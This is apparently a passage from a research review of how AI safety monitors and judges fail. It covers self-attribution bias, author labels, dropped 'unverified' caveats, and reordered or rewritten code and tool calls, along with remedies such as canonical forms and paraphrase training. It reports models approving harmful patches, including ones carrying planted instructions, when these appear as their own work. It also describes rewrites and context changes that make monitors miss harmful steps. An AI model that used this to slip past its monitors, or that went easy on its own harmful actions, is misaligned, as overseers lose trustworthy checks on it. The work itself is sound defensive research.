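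The easiest way to get such a review is to ask for it in the same conversation, right after the agent has produced the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the verdict by placing the same action at different points in conversations with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the user's first message in a new conversation contained the action and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single reply. The last two formats imply that the model is the author without saying so.

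The main experiments used four coding and tool-use datasets. In the first, models wrote patches for real software issues, and each project's tests showed whether a patch worked. For the second, Khullar and colleagues planted harmful instructions in code comments and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. The third had 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake technical support. The fourth simulated an office in which an agent could leak confidential documents by email.

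The patches with test results give the clearest evidence, because the tests show which ratings were right. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

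| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Model's earlier reply | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would not change it. The fall therefore means that the model became worse at telling working patches from faulty ones, not just more generous. Presenting patches as the model's own work raised the ratings of faulty patches the most.

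If the model changed its ratings because working through an issue had taught it more than the finished patch alone could, the ratings should have become more accurate. The baseline also shows that the model could find the faults in its own patches, since it told good patches from faulty ones almost perfectly when it saw them in a new conversation.

In one setting, models were also five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a planted instruction when the patch was presented as their own work. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer, so random variation can't explain the pattern. However, the shifts measured in the computer-use tests cover only cases in which the model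 accepted that it had taken the harmful action, because Khullar and colleagues excluded the others.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of some code. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. It sometimes did, perhaps because the extra text made the situation less like one in which the model had just written the code.

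### Why tests on fixed examples can miss this

Developers usually test a monitor on a saved collection of actions, most of which other models or people wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss most of the bias. They had models rate patches written by one another, placing each patch in the rating model's earlier turn as though that model had written it. Ratings rose above those under the baseline prompt mainly when the model really had written the patch. A stricter-sounding baseline prompt wouldn't explain this, because it should have produced just as large a gap for other models' patches.

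In both formats that implied authorship, AUROC was 0.99 on another model's patches, but 0.92 and 0.89 on the model's own. A developer who used the other model's saved patches to choose an approval threshold would let through more faulty code than expected, because the model would rate its own faulty patches higher than the saved ones.

The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in this comparison, but a caption says that GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the gap between fixed and fresh patches could be a difference between the two models. The fall from the 0.99 baseline would still hold, as would the wider comparison in which many models rated one another's work.

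Fixed examples sometimes still showed the effect. The 200 computer-use scenarios were written in advance, yet ratings changed when an action appeared as the model's own. On essays that the models hadn't written, the average rating moved in the model's favour for only three of the ten models and against it for the other seven, including a shift of 2.4 points out of 10 for Gemma 3 27B. A test on fixed examples can therefore understate the bias or even show it in the wrong direction.

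These results concern monitors that share a conversation with the agent. A monitor that reads each action in a new conversation matches the baseline, even if it is the same model as the agent. The conversations were short, and all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect is unknown for current agents that work for hours.

### Stating who wrote the action

Telling a model that it wrote something affects its rating much less than placing the text in one of its own earlier turns. Khullar and colleagues gave models identical insecure patches in the baseline format and either said that the model had written the patch, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions were typically within 0.5 points of one another on a 10-point scale.

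*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Each of ten models chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because the selections contained no prose, the judges had no clues from writing style. The average score was about 4.9 when a label described a selection as the judge's own and about 4.5 when the label attributed it to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

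The two results are similar in size, since a difference of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range and 0.5 points out of 10 is 5%. Stated authorship probably has a small effect in both settings, and it looks weak in Khullar and colleagues' work because implied authorship had a much larger effect. Story ingredients also have no correct rating, which leaves more room for a label to affect the score. With code, *The Quiet Bundling* gave two coding agents 25 Python snippets, attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody, and found no meaningful sign that the agents favoured their own company's label.

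But the effect on particular texts can be large even when the average effect is small. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three recent models graded four documents for writing quality from 0 to 10, and only the author's name in the filename changed. Each model graded every combination of document and filename 152 times, so random variation had little influence on the averages. The table shows how much higher Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded a document when the filename gave the author as Claude rather than ChatGPT or Gemini.

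| Document | Effect of Claude's name |
|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.75 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.49 |
| Book extract | −0.56 |
| Average | −0.10 |

Anyone who read only the average would conclude that the label hardly mattered. The effect also depended on how the model received the text. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Claude's name raised the grade by 0.7 when Popov put the text in the prompt and lowered it by 0.3 when the model read the text from an uploaded file. Grading prose differs greatly from judging actions, but an experimenter testing a monitor should still report a label's effect on each item as well as the average.

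Labels that indicate the author's competence have a larger effect. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, and attributed the same code to a senior or a junior author. The average effect was 18.4% on their measure, which is based on the gaps in recall and false positive rate between the two labels. Most models flagged less code under the senior label, though some did the opposite.

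Recall and false positive rate moved by nearly the same amount, and precision, the share of flags that were correct, barely changed. The labels made models more or less likely to flag code, but no better at finding flaws. When a label changed a verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable", the model often failed to identify the actual flaw, so some of the new verdicts were correct only by luck. Shahriar and colleagues also tested a report of an earlier scan, which had an average effect of 23.5%. That effect is harder to call an error, because a genuine scan is evidence that a reviewer should take into account. An author's job title is much weaker evidence, and a monitor usually can't check it.

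### Removing the agent's rationale

Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who rewrote tool calls in other formats, also tested each monitor on the original calls with the agent's rationale deleted. Deleting the rationale changes the output's meaning, but it shows how much a monitor depends on the agent's own account. The table gives the results in percentage points on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. The last column repeats the excess flip rate for calls written as shell commands.

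| Monitor | Excess flips | Recall | False positives | Shell: excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 12.5 | 0.0 | +11.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.7 | +0.3 | +3.6 | 2.6 |
| TS-Guard | 4.4 | +4.8 | +1.0 | 15.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 4.0 | +2.3 | +5.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.4 | +1.1 | −3.2 | 0.6 |
| Safiron | 1.6 | +4.0 | +0.1 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
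| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| StepGuard | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 1.1 |

ShieldAgent is missing because its input has no place for a rationale, so deleting one can't affect it.

For every general-purpose model except Qwen, whose verdicts barely changed in either test, removing the agent's rationale changed more verdicts than rewriting the call as a shell command. A sensible monitor should behave this way, because only the first edit removes information. AgentDoG, TS-Guard and Safiron showed the opposite pattern, and rewriting the call changed 27 times as many of Safiron's verdicts as removing the rationale.

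Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer harmless steps without the agent's rationale. The published rates imply that it stopped flagging about 40 of the 868 harmless steps and began flagging 12 others, while its recall didn't fall. Demirkiran and Ernstberger think this happened because the rationales on AgentDojo repeat the planted instruction, which can make an innocent step look as if it follows that instruction. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits Anthropic's experience that its monitor worked better without the agent's prose.

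Llama, Nemotron and AgentDoG moved the other way and blocked more harmless steps, presumably because the rationale had made them more likely to judge a step safe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger add that Llama missed more harmful steps, but its recall was unchanged. This suggests that while Llama missed 26 harmful steps it had caught before, it also caught about 27 it had previously missed, so its verdicts on harmful steps changed but did not get worse overall.

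Most studies of reworded rationales have tested judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. One of these, *Gaming the Judge* (2026), found that changes of tone in web agents' reasoning affected verdicts less than false claims did.

#### Hiding the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's control, which withheld the user's request from Gemini 3.8 Flash, had different effects on the two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, Gemini caught 98% of the harmful steps and flagged 1% of the harmless ones with or without the request. Deleting the rationale as well as the request flipped only 0.6 points more verdicts than the placebo. The planted instruction is in the history, and Gemini seems to have recognised the attack from that alone, without needing to compare the action with the user's request.

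On AgentHarm, where the user's request is malicious, withholding the request lowered recall from 83% to 76%. Deleting the rationale as well lowered it by another 4.4 points, as described earlier.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that monitors read intent from the rationale, which is too strong because Gemini didn't need the rationale when it had the request. The numbers are also small. Gemini newly missed 11 harmful steps, and the size of the fall implies that it newly caught about two. An exact McNemar test on 11 against two gives a p-value of 0.02, without adjusting for steps that come from the same run. The control covered only Gemini, so it can't explain why AgentDoG or Llama reacted as they did.

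If an operator hides the request, perhaps for privacy, a monitor like this one would therefore rely more on the agent's description of its own purpose. That description is a poor substitute for the request if the agent itself is under suspicion.

### Losing the note that a claim is unverified

In larger systems, a monitor may never see the original messages. One model proposes an action, another summarises the discussion, a third shortens the summary for storage, and the monitor reads only the shortened version. Each rewrite is meant to change the wording but not the meaning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when this process keeps a claim that an action is authorised but drops the note that nobody has verified the claim.

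Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. Eleven monitors read each request in four versions: with no claim of authorisation, with a claim marked as unverified, with the same claim unmarked, and with a claim marked as verified. The table shows how often each of five monitors approved. For the Llama and Qwen models, the figure is the average probability the model assigned to approval.

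| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Unmarked | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

The first four monitors approved far more requests once the mark was gone, and treated an unmarked claim almost the same as a verified one. Qwen2.5 3B approved nearly every request that came with a claim, whether or not the claim was marked. Five other small models also approved most requests despite the mark.

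Part of the effect comes from the unverified mark acting as a general warning. Qwen2.5 14B approved 75% of the risky requests when no claim was made, and the mark pushed approval well below that level. The mark also made some monitors less likely to approve harmless requests. Llama's approval of 16 routine requests fell from 70% to 40%.

These flips don't show sensitivity to form, because the two versions give the monitor different information. The correct verdict is still the same for both, since a claim without a warning is also unverified. Hu argues that a monitor should refuse or escalate these requests until someone has verified the claim. The monitors wrongly treated the absence of a warning as confirmation. The system around them is partly responsible, because a monitor that receives a bare statement of authorisation has no evidence that an earlier version carried a warning.

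#### How often ordinary summaries lose the note

Hu then checked whether ordinary components drop the statement that the authorisation is unverified. Two language models labelled 60 summaries and 250 memory notes that had been shortened for storage. Only 10% to 13% of the summaries omitted the unverified status, and nearly all of those came from the smallest of the five summarising models. Among the shortened memory notes, 36% to 90% presented the authorisation as fact, depending on the model.

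When Hu chained a summariser, a memory component and a monitor together, approval of the risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81% across three monitors. The monitors also became less cautious about the routine requests, and their rejection rate for these fell from 47–100% to zero.

The chain's summariser was very small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the monitors were small too. Removing the mark had a weaker effect on two benchmarks that Hu didn't write. Average approval of unsafe actions on ATBench rose from 63% to 74%, and approval of harmful prompts on WildGuard rose from 23% to 30%. Larger models may handle unverified claims better, though newer ones aren't always an improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This describes the model's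 behaviour as an agent, which may differ from its behaviour as a monitor.

A better summariser didn't solve the problem either. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the summaries, they mentioned the missing verification 98% of the time, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the authorisation. An experimenter who only searched for the caveat would have judged nearly all of these summaries faithful.

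## Experiments that reorder steps or rewrite code without changing what it does

An agent can often take the same steps in a different order, or write different code that does the same job. A monitor should give the same verdict on both versions if they mean the same thing. Order and code structure sometimes affect meaning, so an experimenter has to show that each change preserved it.

### When an agent can swap two steps

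An agent can swap two steps without changing the outcome if neither step reads or changes anything that the other one changes. For example, it can email Harbour House about a late check-in before or after adding the dates to the traveller's calendar. But it can't swap asking for permission to delete a file with deleting it, because the deletion should depend on the user's answer.

Software often doesn't enforce such dependencies. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk whose refund tool, like a real payment system, pays out even if the agent never checked that the customer was eligible. An eligible customer gets the same refund whether the agent checks before, afterwards or not at all. Comparing final balances would therefore make the two steps look independent, but the desk's written procedure requires the check first. So a monitor has to count the information the agent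 was supposed to act on as part of what a step "reads".

A language model agent receives the whole history before it chooses each action, so any earlier result could in principle have influenced any later step. The safest steps to swap are probably ones whose results contain nothing the agent could act on, such as two steps that each return only a confirmation that a message was sent.

### The same evidence in a different order

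Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether reordering independent steps in an agent's run changes a monitor's verdict.

The closest test reorders the evidence given to a judge. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) took 98 proposed tool calls from simulated customer-service conversations and put each in a JSON packet with the conversation and the company's policy. Seven judges decided whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Bounite and Iklassov then shuffled the packet's named fields without changing any of the content. Under JSON's rules, the order of an object's fields has no meaning, so the original and shuffled packets were equivalent.

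| Judge | Orders tried | Calls that got different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11 | 17% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 9 | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B | 11 | 89–91% |

These percentages count a call if any of the orders changed the decision. For the six judges other than Gemini, two random orders led to different decisions in 7% to 47% of cases. Two identical packets did so in at most 2.8% of cases, so noise explains little of the difference between orders. Gemini's decisions differed across the orders on 7 of 98 calls, which implies that any two orders led to different decisions on only 2% to 4% of calls. When Gemini received the same packet again, it changed 1 decision out of 98.

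Gemini 3.8 Flash is also the model that changed none of its verdicts on AgentDojo when Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote tool calls as Python or shell commands. It may be more sensitive to order than to format, or applying a company's policy may produce more close decisions than spotting a planted instruction does.

All of Gemini's changes were between allowing and blocking a call. Whenever Qwen3.8 27B or K2-Horizon changed its verdict on a call, it likewise allowed the call in one order and blocked it in another. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, 82% to 92% of the calls with changed verdicts varied only between allowing the action and asking the user, which is a milder inconsistency.

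Order can also vary unintentionally. Bounite and Iklassov found that the ASB benchmark stores an agent's tools in a Python structure whose order depends on a random number drawn when the program starts. Two runs on the same server gave identical results when that number was fixed, but changing it altered up to 17% of an agent's results, although the overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points. They measured whether attacks on agents succeeded, not monitors' verdicts. But a monitor may also receive a list of tools, and an experimenter who didn't control its order could find no differences between repeated runs and then mistake the effect of a reordered list for the effect of a rewrite.

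### Judges that read each step

A judge that ignores an agent's steps would pass any test that reorders them, so it matters whether judges use the steps. Mohammadi tested this with 100 correct runs of the support desk and 300 runs that each contained one fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct version.

When Qwen2.5 14B received only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type. Its input was the same as for the correct run, so it could not have detected any of the faults, and it flagged the correct versions just as often. When it received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

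Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the correct runs they came from. This difference was 0 for the judge that received only the reply and 1 for the judge that checked each step. It was 0.69 when the judge could read every step but was told to assess only the reply. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one, so its difference was also close to 0.

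The 14B judge caught all 50 refunds that the agent made without checking eligibility, so it could notice a missing step. But Mohammadi didn't test runs where the check came after the refund, or runs that differed only by a harmless swap.

One result suggests that a monitor could flag harmless variation. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the agent to use tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, and raised no false alarms on the correct runs, which all followed the same script. When a language model handled 60 cases instead, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main rule checker had passed. Some of those 27 may have been faulty, because the main checker can't detect a wrong tool. However, the step-checking judge flagged only four of the 47, so many of the 27 were probably acceptable runs that departed from the script.

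*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine edits to agent runs, such as removing a step or substituting the wrong tool, but gives no results for them. All nine are meant to make the run worse, so they test whether a judge detects damage. The edit that repeats steps unnecessarily might suit a consistency test for a safety monitor, since looking up the same train time twice is wasteful but not dangerous.

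### When two programs do the same thing

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if, for every input, they produce the same output and effects, such as the files they write and the messages they send. Researchers can rarely prove equivalence for realistic code, and Hort and colleagues' results show that they can't rely on the rewriting rules alone, so they combine several weaker checks.

Compiling the rewritten program shows only that it is still valid code, while running its tests shows that it behaves the same way on the inputs the tests cover. If the program is small and self-contained, a person can check it more thoroughly by reading all of the code. If the original contains a security flaw, the experimenter also has to confirm that the flaw survived, since a program can pass all its ordinary tests with or without it. One way is to run the new version on an input known to crash the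 original.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested monitors on tool calls written as code, but each call was a single line. For longer programs, the closest task to monitoring an agent's code that researchers have measured is reviewing code for security flaws.

An earlier paper, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), tested models that judge whether code works correctly. Six models judged 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions to programming problems before and after various edits. Four of the six kinds of edit added comments that made claims about the code or its author, so they changed more than the code's form. The other two renamed variables or added functions that the program never used. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, those two edits changed GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 7.7 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by at most 11.7. Gemini mostly became more lenient,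 accepting more correct and more incorrect programs.

### Reviewing rewritten code for security flaws

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, applied four rules to 23,144 functions from real C and C++ projects: negating a condition and rearranging its branches, splitting a compound condition, converting one kind of loop into another, and reversing a comparison. Average performance fell by 1.3% to 15.8%, depending on the rule. One small model, UniXCoder, lost only 0.1% on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to training that helps it treat different versions of the same code alike.

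Li and colleagues' test may exaggerate the drop. They applied each rule separately at every place where it fitted, which produced 48,182 rewritten functions. A function with ten loops could therefore yield ten versions under the loop rule, while a function with no loops yielded none, so the rewritten set probably had a larger share of long, complicated functions than the original set. If they compared the two sets as wholes, some of the drop came from these harder functions rather than from the rewriting.

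A small average change in accuracy can also hide larger changes in the errors models make. When Li and colleagues replaced all variable names and text strings with neutral placeholders, balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average. The models flagged fewer safe functions but missed more flawed ones, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

#### Stable accuracy with changing verdicts

Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer example of this cancellation in *LLMxCPG*. Their detector extracts the lines relevant to a possible flaw and passes them to a fine-tuned language model with 32 billion parameters. They tested it on code they had changed by renaming parameters, adding code that never runs, moving a function body into a separate function, or removing comments. Removing comments had no effect because the extraction step discards them.

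The table shows one of the other rewrites for each of two datasets.

| | PrimeVul: original | PrimeVul: rewritten | SVEN: original | SVEN: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 67.5% | 60% | 62% |
| Recall | 45% | 67.5% | 95% | 63% |
| Precision | 100% | 67.5% | 56% | 63% |

The PrimeVul test had 40 flawed and 40 safe functions. The published rates imply that the detector flagged 18 flawed functions and no safe ones before the rewrite, and 27 flawed and 13 safe ones afterwards. At least 22 of its 80 verdicts (28%) must have changed, yet accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, or four functions.

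On SVEN the verdicts moved the other way. The detector missed many more flawed functions, but its false positive rate fell from about 75% to 38%, so its accuracy rose slightly. Lekssays and colleagues describe the detector as robust to these rewrites. Its accuracy was fairly stable even though many of its verdicts on individual functions changed, but someone who relied on it to catch flaws in code like SVEN's would care much more about the fall in recall than about accuracy.

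The choice of threshold may have contributed. Lekssays and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, using 20 labelled examples. If rewriting the code shifted most scores up or down, many could have crossed a threshold that suited only the original code. The verdicts would still depend on form, but an operator might be able to partly correct this by using more varied examples to set the threshold.

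#### Whether the stated reason survives

A reviewer can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether code was vulnerable and why. The first test used 114 real vulnerabilities and the corrected versions of the same code. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a verified account of the flaw, and its assessments agreed with experts' about 95% of the time. The explanation was wrong for 30.3% of the models' correct verdicts.

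To test rewriting, Lu and colleagues switched to 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection for testing tools that search for flaws. They removed comments and names that gave the answer away, then applied 26 kinds of behaviour-preserving change without altering the lines that caused each flaw. Every new version had to compile, and two people had to confirm that its meaning was the same. Five versions needed revision before they passed.

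Lu and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall, and counted a flaw as found only if the explanation was also right.

| Prompt | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 53.5 | 26.8 | 26.7 points |
| Code and the type of flaw to look for | 62.0 | 47.5 | 14.5 points |

A model would lose credit if it still called a flawed program vulnerable but now gave the wrong cause, so these drops in score don't measure how many verdicts changed. The scores also capture failures that a verdict-only test would miss. If a monitor flags an agent's script for the wrong reason, the person who investigates may not find the stated problem and may dismiss the alarm.

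Each model's recall was based on only about 50 flawed programs, so the average over ten models is more reliable than any single result. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on the rewritten programs when it was given the type of flaw. It also identified the code as altered. The Juliet programs have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them and done better on the originals partly for that reason.

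### Agents that search whole projects for flaws

The models in those studies were from 2025 or earlier. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as agents that could explore an entire software project. Each agent had to find a known flaw and produce an input that crashed the flawed version of the software but not the corrected one.

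Zhu and colleagues collected 21 kinds of change that programmers make during ordinary maintenance and had a coding agent apply them to the projects. They rebuilt each project, ran its tests and replayed an input known to trigger the flaw. The average success rate across six combinations of model and agent software fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the rewritten code. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, it fell more, from 63.3% to 36.8%.

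Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol tests up to nine times per task, average success on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%. Success was 66.7% on reformatted code, which served as a control.

The choice of tasks probably enlarged the effect, however. Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. This favours projects whose original code happened to be easy for the agent to follow, so changed versions would tend to be harder. In a small follow-up on four tasks, they applied four of the changes in reverse, and average success fell from 50% to about 15%. If a change and its opposite both make a task harder, the original version may have been unusually easy.

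A fall in success also doesn't give a flip rate. If each task had a single result before and after rewriting, a fall from 32.8% to 20.4% could mean that anywhere from 12% to 53% of the results changed. And a failed search isn't a verdict that the code is safe. In about 80% of the failed runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent built and submitted an input to trigger a flaw, but the input didn't work.

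### Harder to read or judged by its surface

One program can be much harder to understand than another that behaves identically. A reviewer can see at once what a script books if the Harbour House booking is in one function, but if the details are spread over three files, the reviewer has to find and connect them, and even a careful person might make a mistake. A model's performance can therefore fall after code is rewritten, even if the model never relied on superficial cues such as familiar names or layout.

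Layout changes help to separate the two explanations because they don't alter the program's logic. Li and colleagues found that removing line breaks lowered the performance of PDBERT, a small model with 125 million parameters, by about 6.9%. Difficulty in following the logic can't easily explain that drop. PDBERT was trained on code with line breaks, and the different layout was enough to affect its verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on reformatted code as on the original, so it doesn't seem to depend on layout. It may still depend on other surface cues, because its success fell sharply after one edit that kept the code's structure but barely changed after another that altered it. An edit can both remove a familiar cue and make the code harder to understand, so these results don't show which explanation matters more for recent models.

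Hard-to-read code affects monitors too, but they should respond to it differently. A monitor that can't work out what a script does has good reason to pass it to a person, and needlessly complicated code may itself be suspicious. A monitor may therefore be justified in flagging the tangled version of a script and clearing the plain one, but it makes an error if it clears a harmful script because the code has become harder to read.

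Finding an accidental flaw also differs from judging an agent's action. The flaw may be one missing check in thousands of lines, whereas a monitor usually has to decide what a short script does and whether the user asked for it. A script that deletes the traveller's bookings is generally much easier to recognise than a subtle memory error, so rewriting may affect monitors less than it affected these reviewers.

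## Ways to make a monitor's verdicts more consistent, and how well they work

If a monitor gives different verdicts on equivalent actions, its operator can change the text it receives, retrain it, or run it on several versions of each action and combine the verdicts. A better prompt can also help, as Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. All of these remedies can make a monitor more consistent without making it more accurate, so tests of them should report error rates as well as how often the verdict changes between equivalent actions.

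### Converting actions to one standard form

A program can convert every action to a canonical form, which is one standard way of writing it, before the monitor reads it. Equivalent versions then become the same text. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote such a program, about forty lines long, for their Python and shell versions of tool calls. It extracts the tool name and arguments and rebuilds the original JSON call.

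Call the rewriting $r$, the conversion $c$ and the monitor $f$. If the conversion exactly undoes the rewriting, then for every action $a$

$$c(r(a)) = a, \quad \text{so} \quad f(c(r(a))) = f(a)$$

After conversion, the monitor receives its original input, so only its ordinary noise can change the verdict. No experiment is needed to show that, for these formats, conversion would remove the whole 21- to 47-point rise in the false positive rates of four guards.

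Conversion restores the original verdict even when that verdict was wrong. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard's false positive rate would fall back from 29% to 8%, but its recall would also fall back from 95% to 88%. AgentDoG would flag 63% of harmless steps instead of 92%, which is still far too many for most uses.

The method works because each rewritten call contains the tool's name and every argument, but ordinary code often lacks some of this information. Suppose an agent writes a script that looks up the prices of several hotels and books the cheapest. The script doesn't contain the name of the hotel it will book, so no parser can fill in that argument, and running the script to find out would defeat the purpose of checking it first. A script with loops, conditions and several actions also has no single call to recover. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore say that their parser is not a defence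 for arbitrary code written by agents.

A converter therefore needs a rule for text it can't fully parse, and the safest is probably to pass on the original unchanged. If the converter kept only the part it understood, the monitor would receive a well-formed call with some of the action missing, much like the records without tool calls that Xia and colleagues studied.

No parser exists for free prose, but a language model can try to convert it back into the original call. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the exact call from 91% of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tightly controlled sentences, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 573 of the 600 it tried. Prose flipped at most 3 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo, so a converter that gets 5% to 10% of sentences wrong could introduce more errors than it removes.

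#### Standardising commands and effects

*CARE* (2026) converts real shell commands to a standard form. Its first stage removes wrappers around a command, standardises the syntax and undoes simple disguises. Later stages parse the command into a tree without running it and check which files it would affect. The system allows or denies clear cases and sends some of the undecided ones to a language model. The conversion is less exact than Demirkiran and Ernstberger's parser, because two commands with the same effect can still have different standard forms, but it covers commands that agents actually write.

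*AIRGuard* (2026) goes further and standardises what an action does. It converts each tool call into

$$\bar{a} = (\kappa, y, e, s)$$

where $\kappa$ is the type of action, chosen from a fixed list, $y$ is the target, $e$ is the expected effect and $s$ is the source that most directly led the agent to propose the action. For the hotel booking, these might be "make a reservation", Harbour House, two nights reserved from 18 December, and the traveller's message. If a planted instruction on a review page had prompted the same booking, only $s$ would differ, which is the difference a monitor most needs to know about.

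This form can give the same representation to versions that share no syntax. However, a person or program has to judge what the effect will be and identify the source before the action runs, and the monitor receives any mistake in either as fact. A fixed list of action types can also hide differences that matter, such as whether a booking is refundable.

A much simpler conversion, sorting a JSON packet's fields alphabetically, would remove the order effects that Bounite and Iklassov found, because all the shuffled packets would become identical. Alphabetical order might not produce the best decisions, though, so the operator would still have to compare error rates under several orders before choosing one.

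### Training a guard on paraphrases

Free text has no exact canonical form, so Pinneri and Louizos tried to train the guard model to ignore changes in wording that don't change the meaning. Their method has four steps and needs no human safety labels.

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of a reply.
2. A model acting as a judge discards paraphrases that it thinks changed the meaning.
3. The guard scores each remaining version, and a formula turns the scores into one target for the whole set.
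4. Training adjusts the guard to bring every version's score closer to the target.

If $p_i$ is the guard's estimate of the probability that version $i$ is safe, and $\hat{p}$ is the target, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - \hat{p}\right|$$

Pinneri and Louizos trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card. At each step, a formula combines the guard's own scores into the training target, so the results depend heavily on that formula.

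#### Why averaging fails

The formula above does not depend on whether a reply is harmful, so a guard that scored every reply 0.99 would have zero loss and be perfectly consistent.

Suppose a guard scores five versions of a hostile reply at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe, so it flags three of the five. The mean is 0.52, and training the guard towards that mean would teach it to mark all five as safe.

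Something like this happened in the experiment when the mean was the target. None of the larger guards' confidently safe verdicts flipped, but scores rose so much that some guards no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe. The guards still flagged some replies. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels and many unsafe replies, fell by only about 1%, far less than it would have if they had called everything safe.

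The target that Pinneri and Louizos recommend takes account of skew, meaning that a few scores lie far to one side of the rest. They first convert each score to log-odds, $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and then measure skew from the quartiles:

$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

If a few versions look much safer than the others, $B$ is positive and the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, $B$ is negative and the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly on the unsafe side. In the example, $B$ is about 0.85, so the target is 0.25 and the guard learns to flag all five versions.

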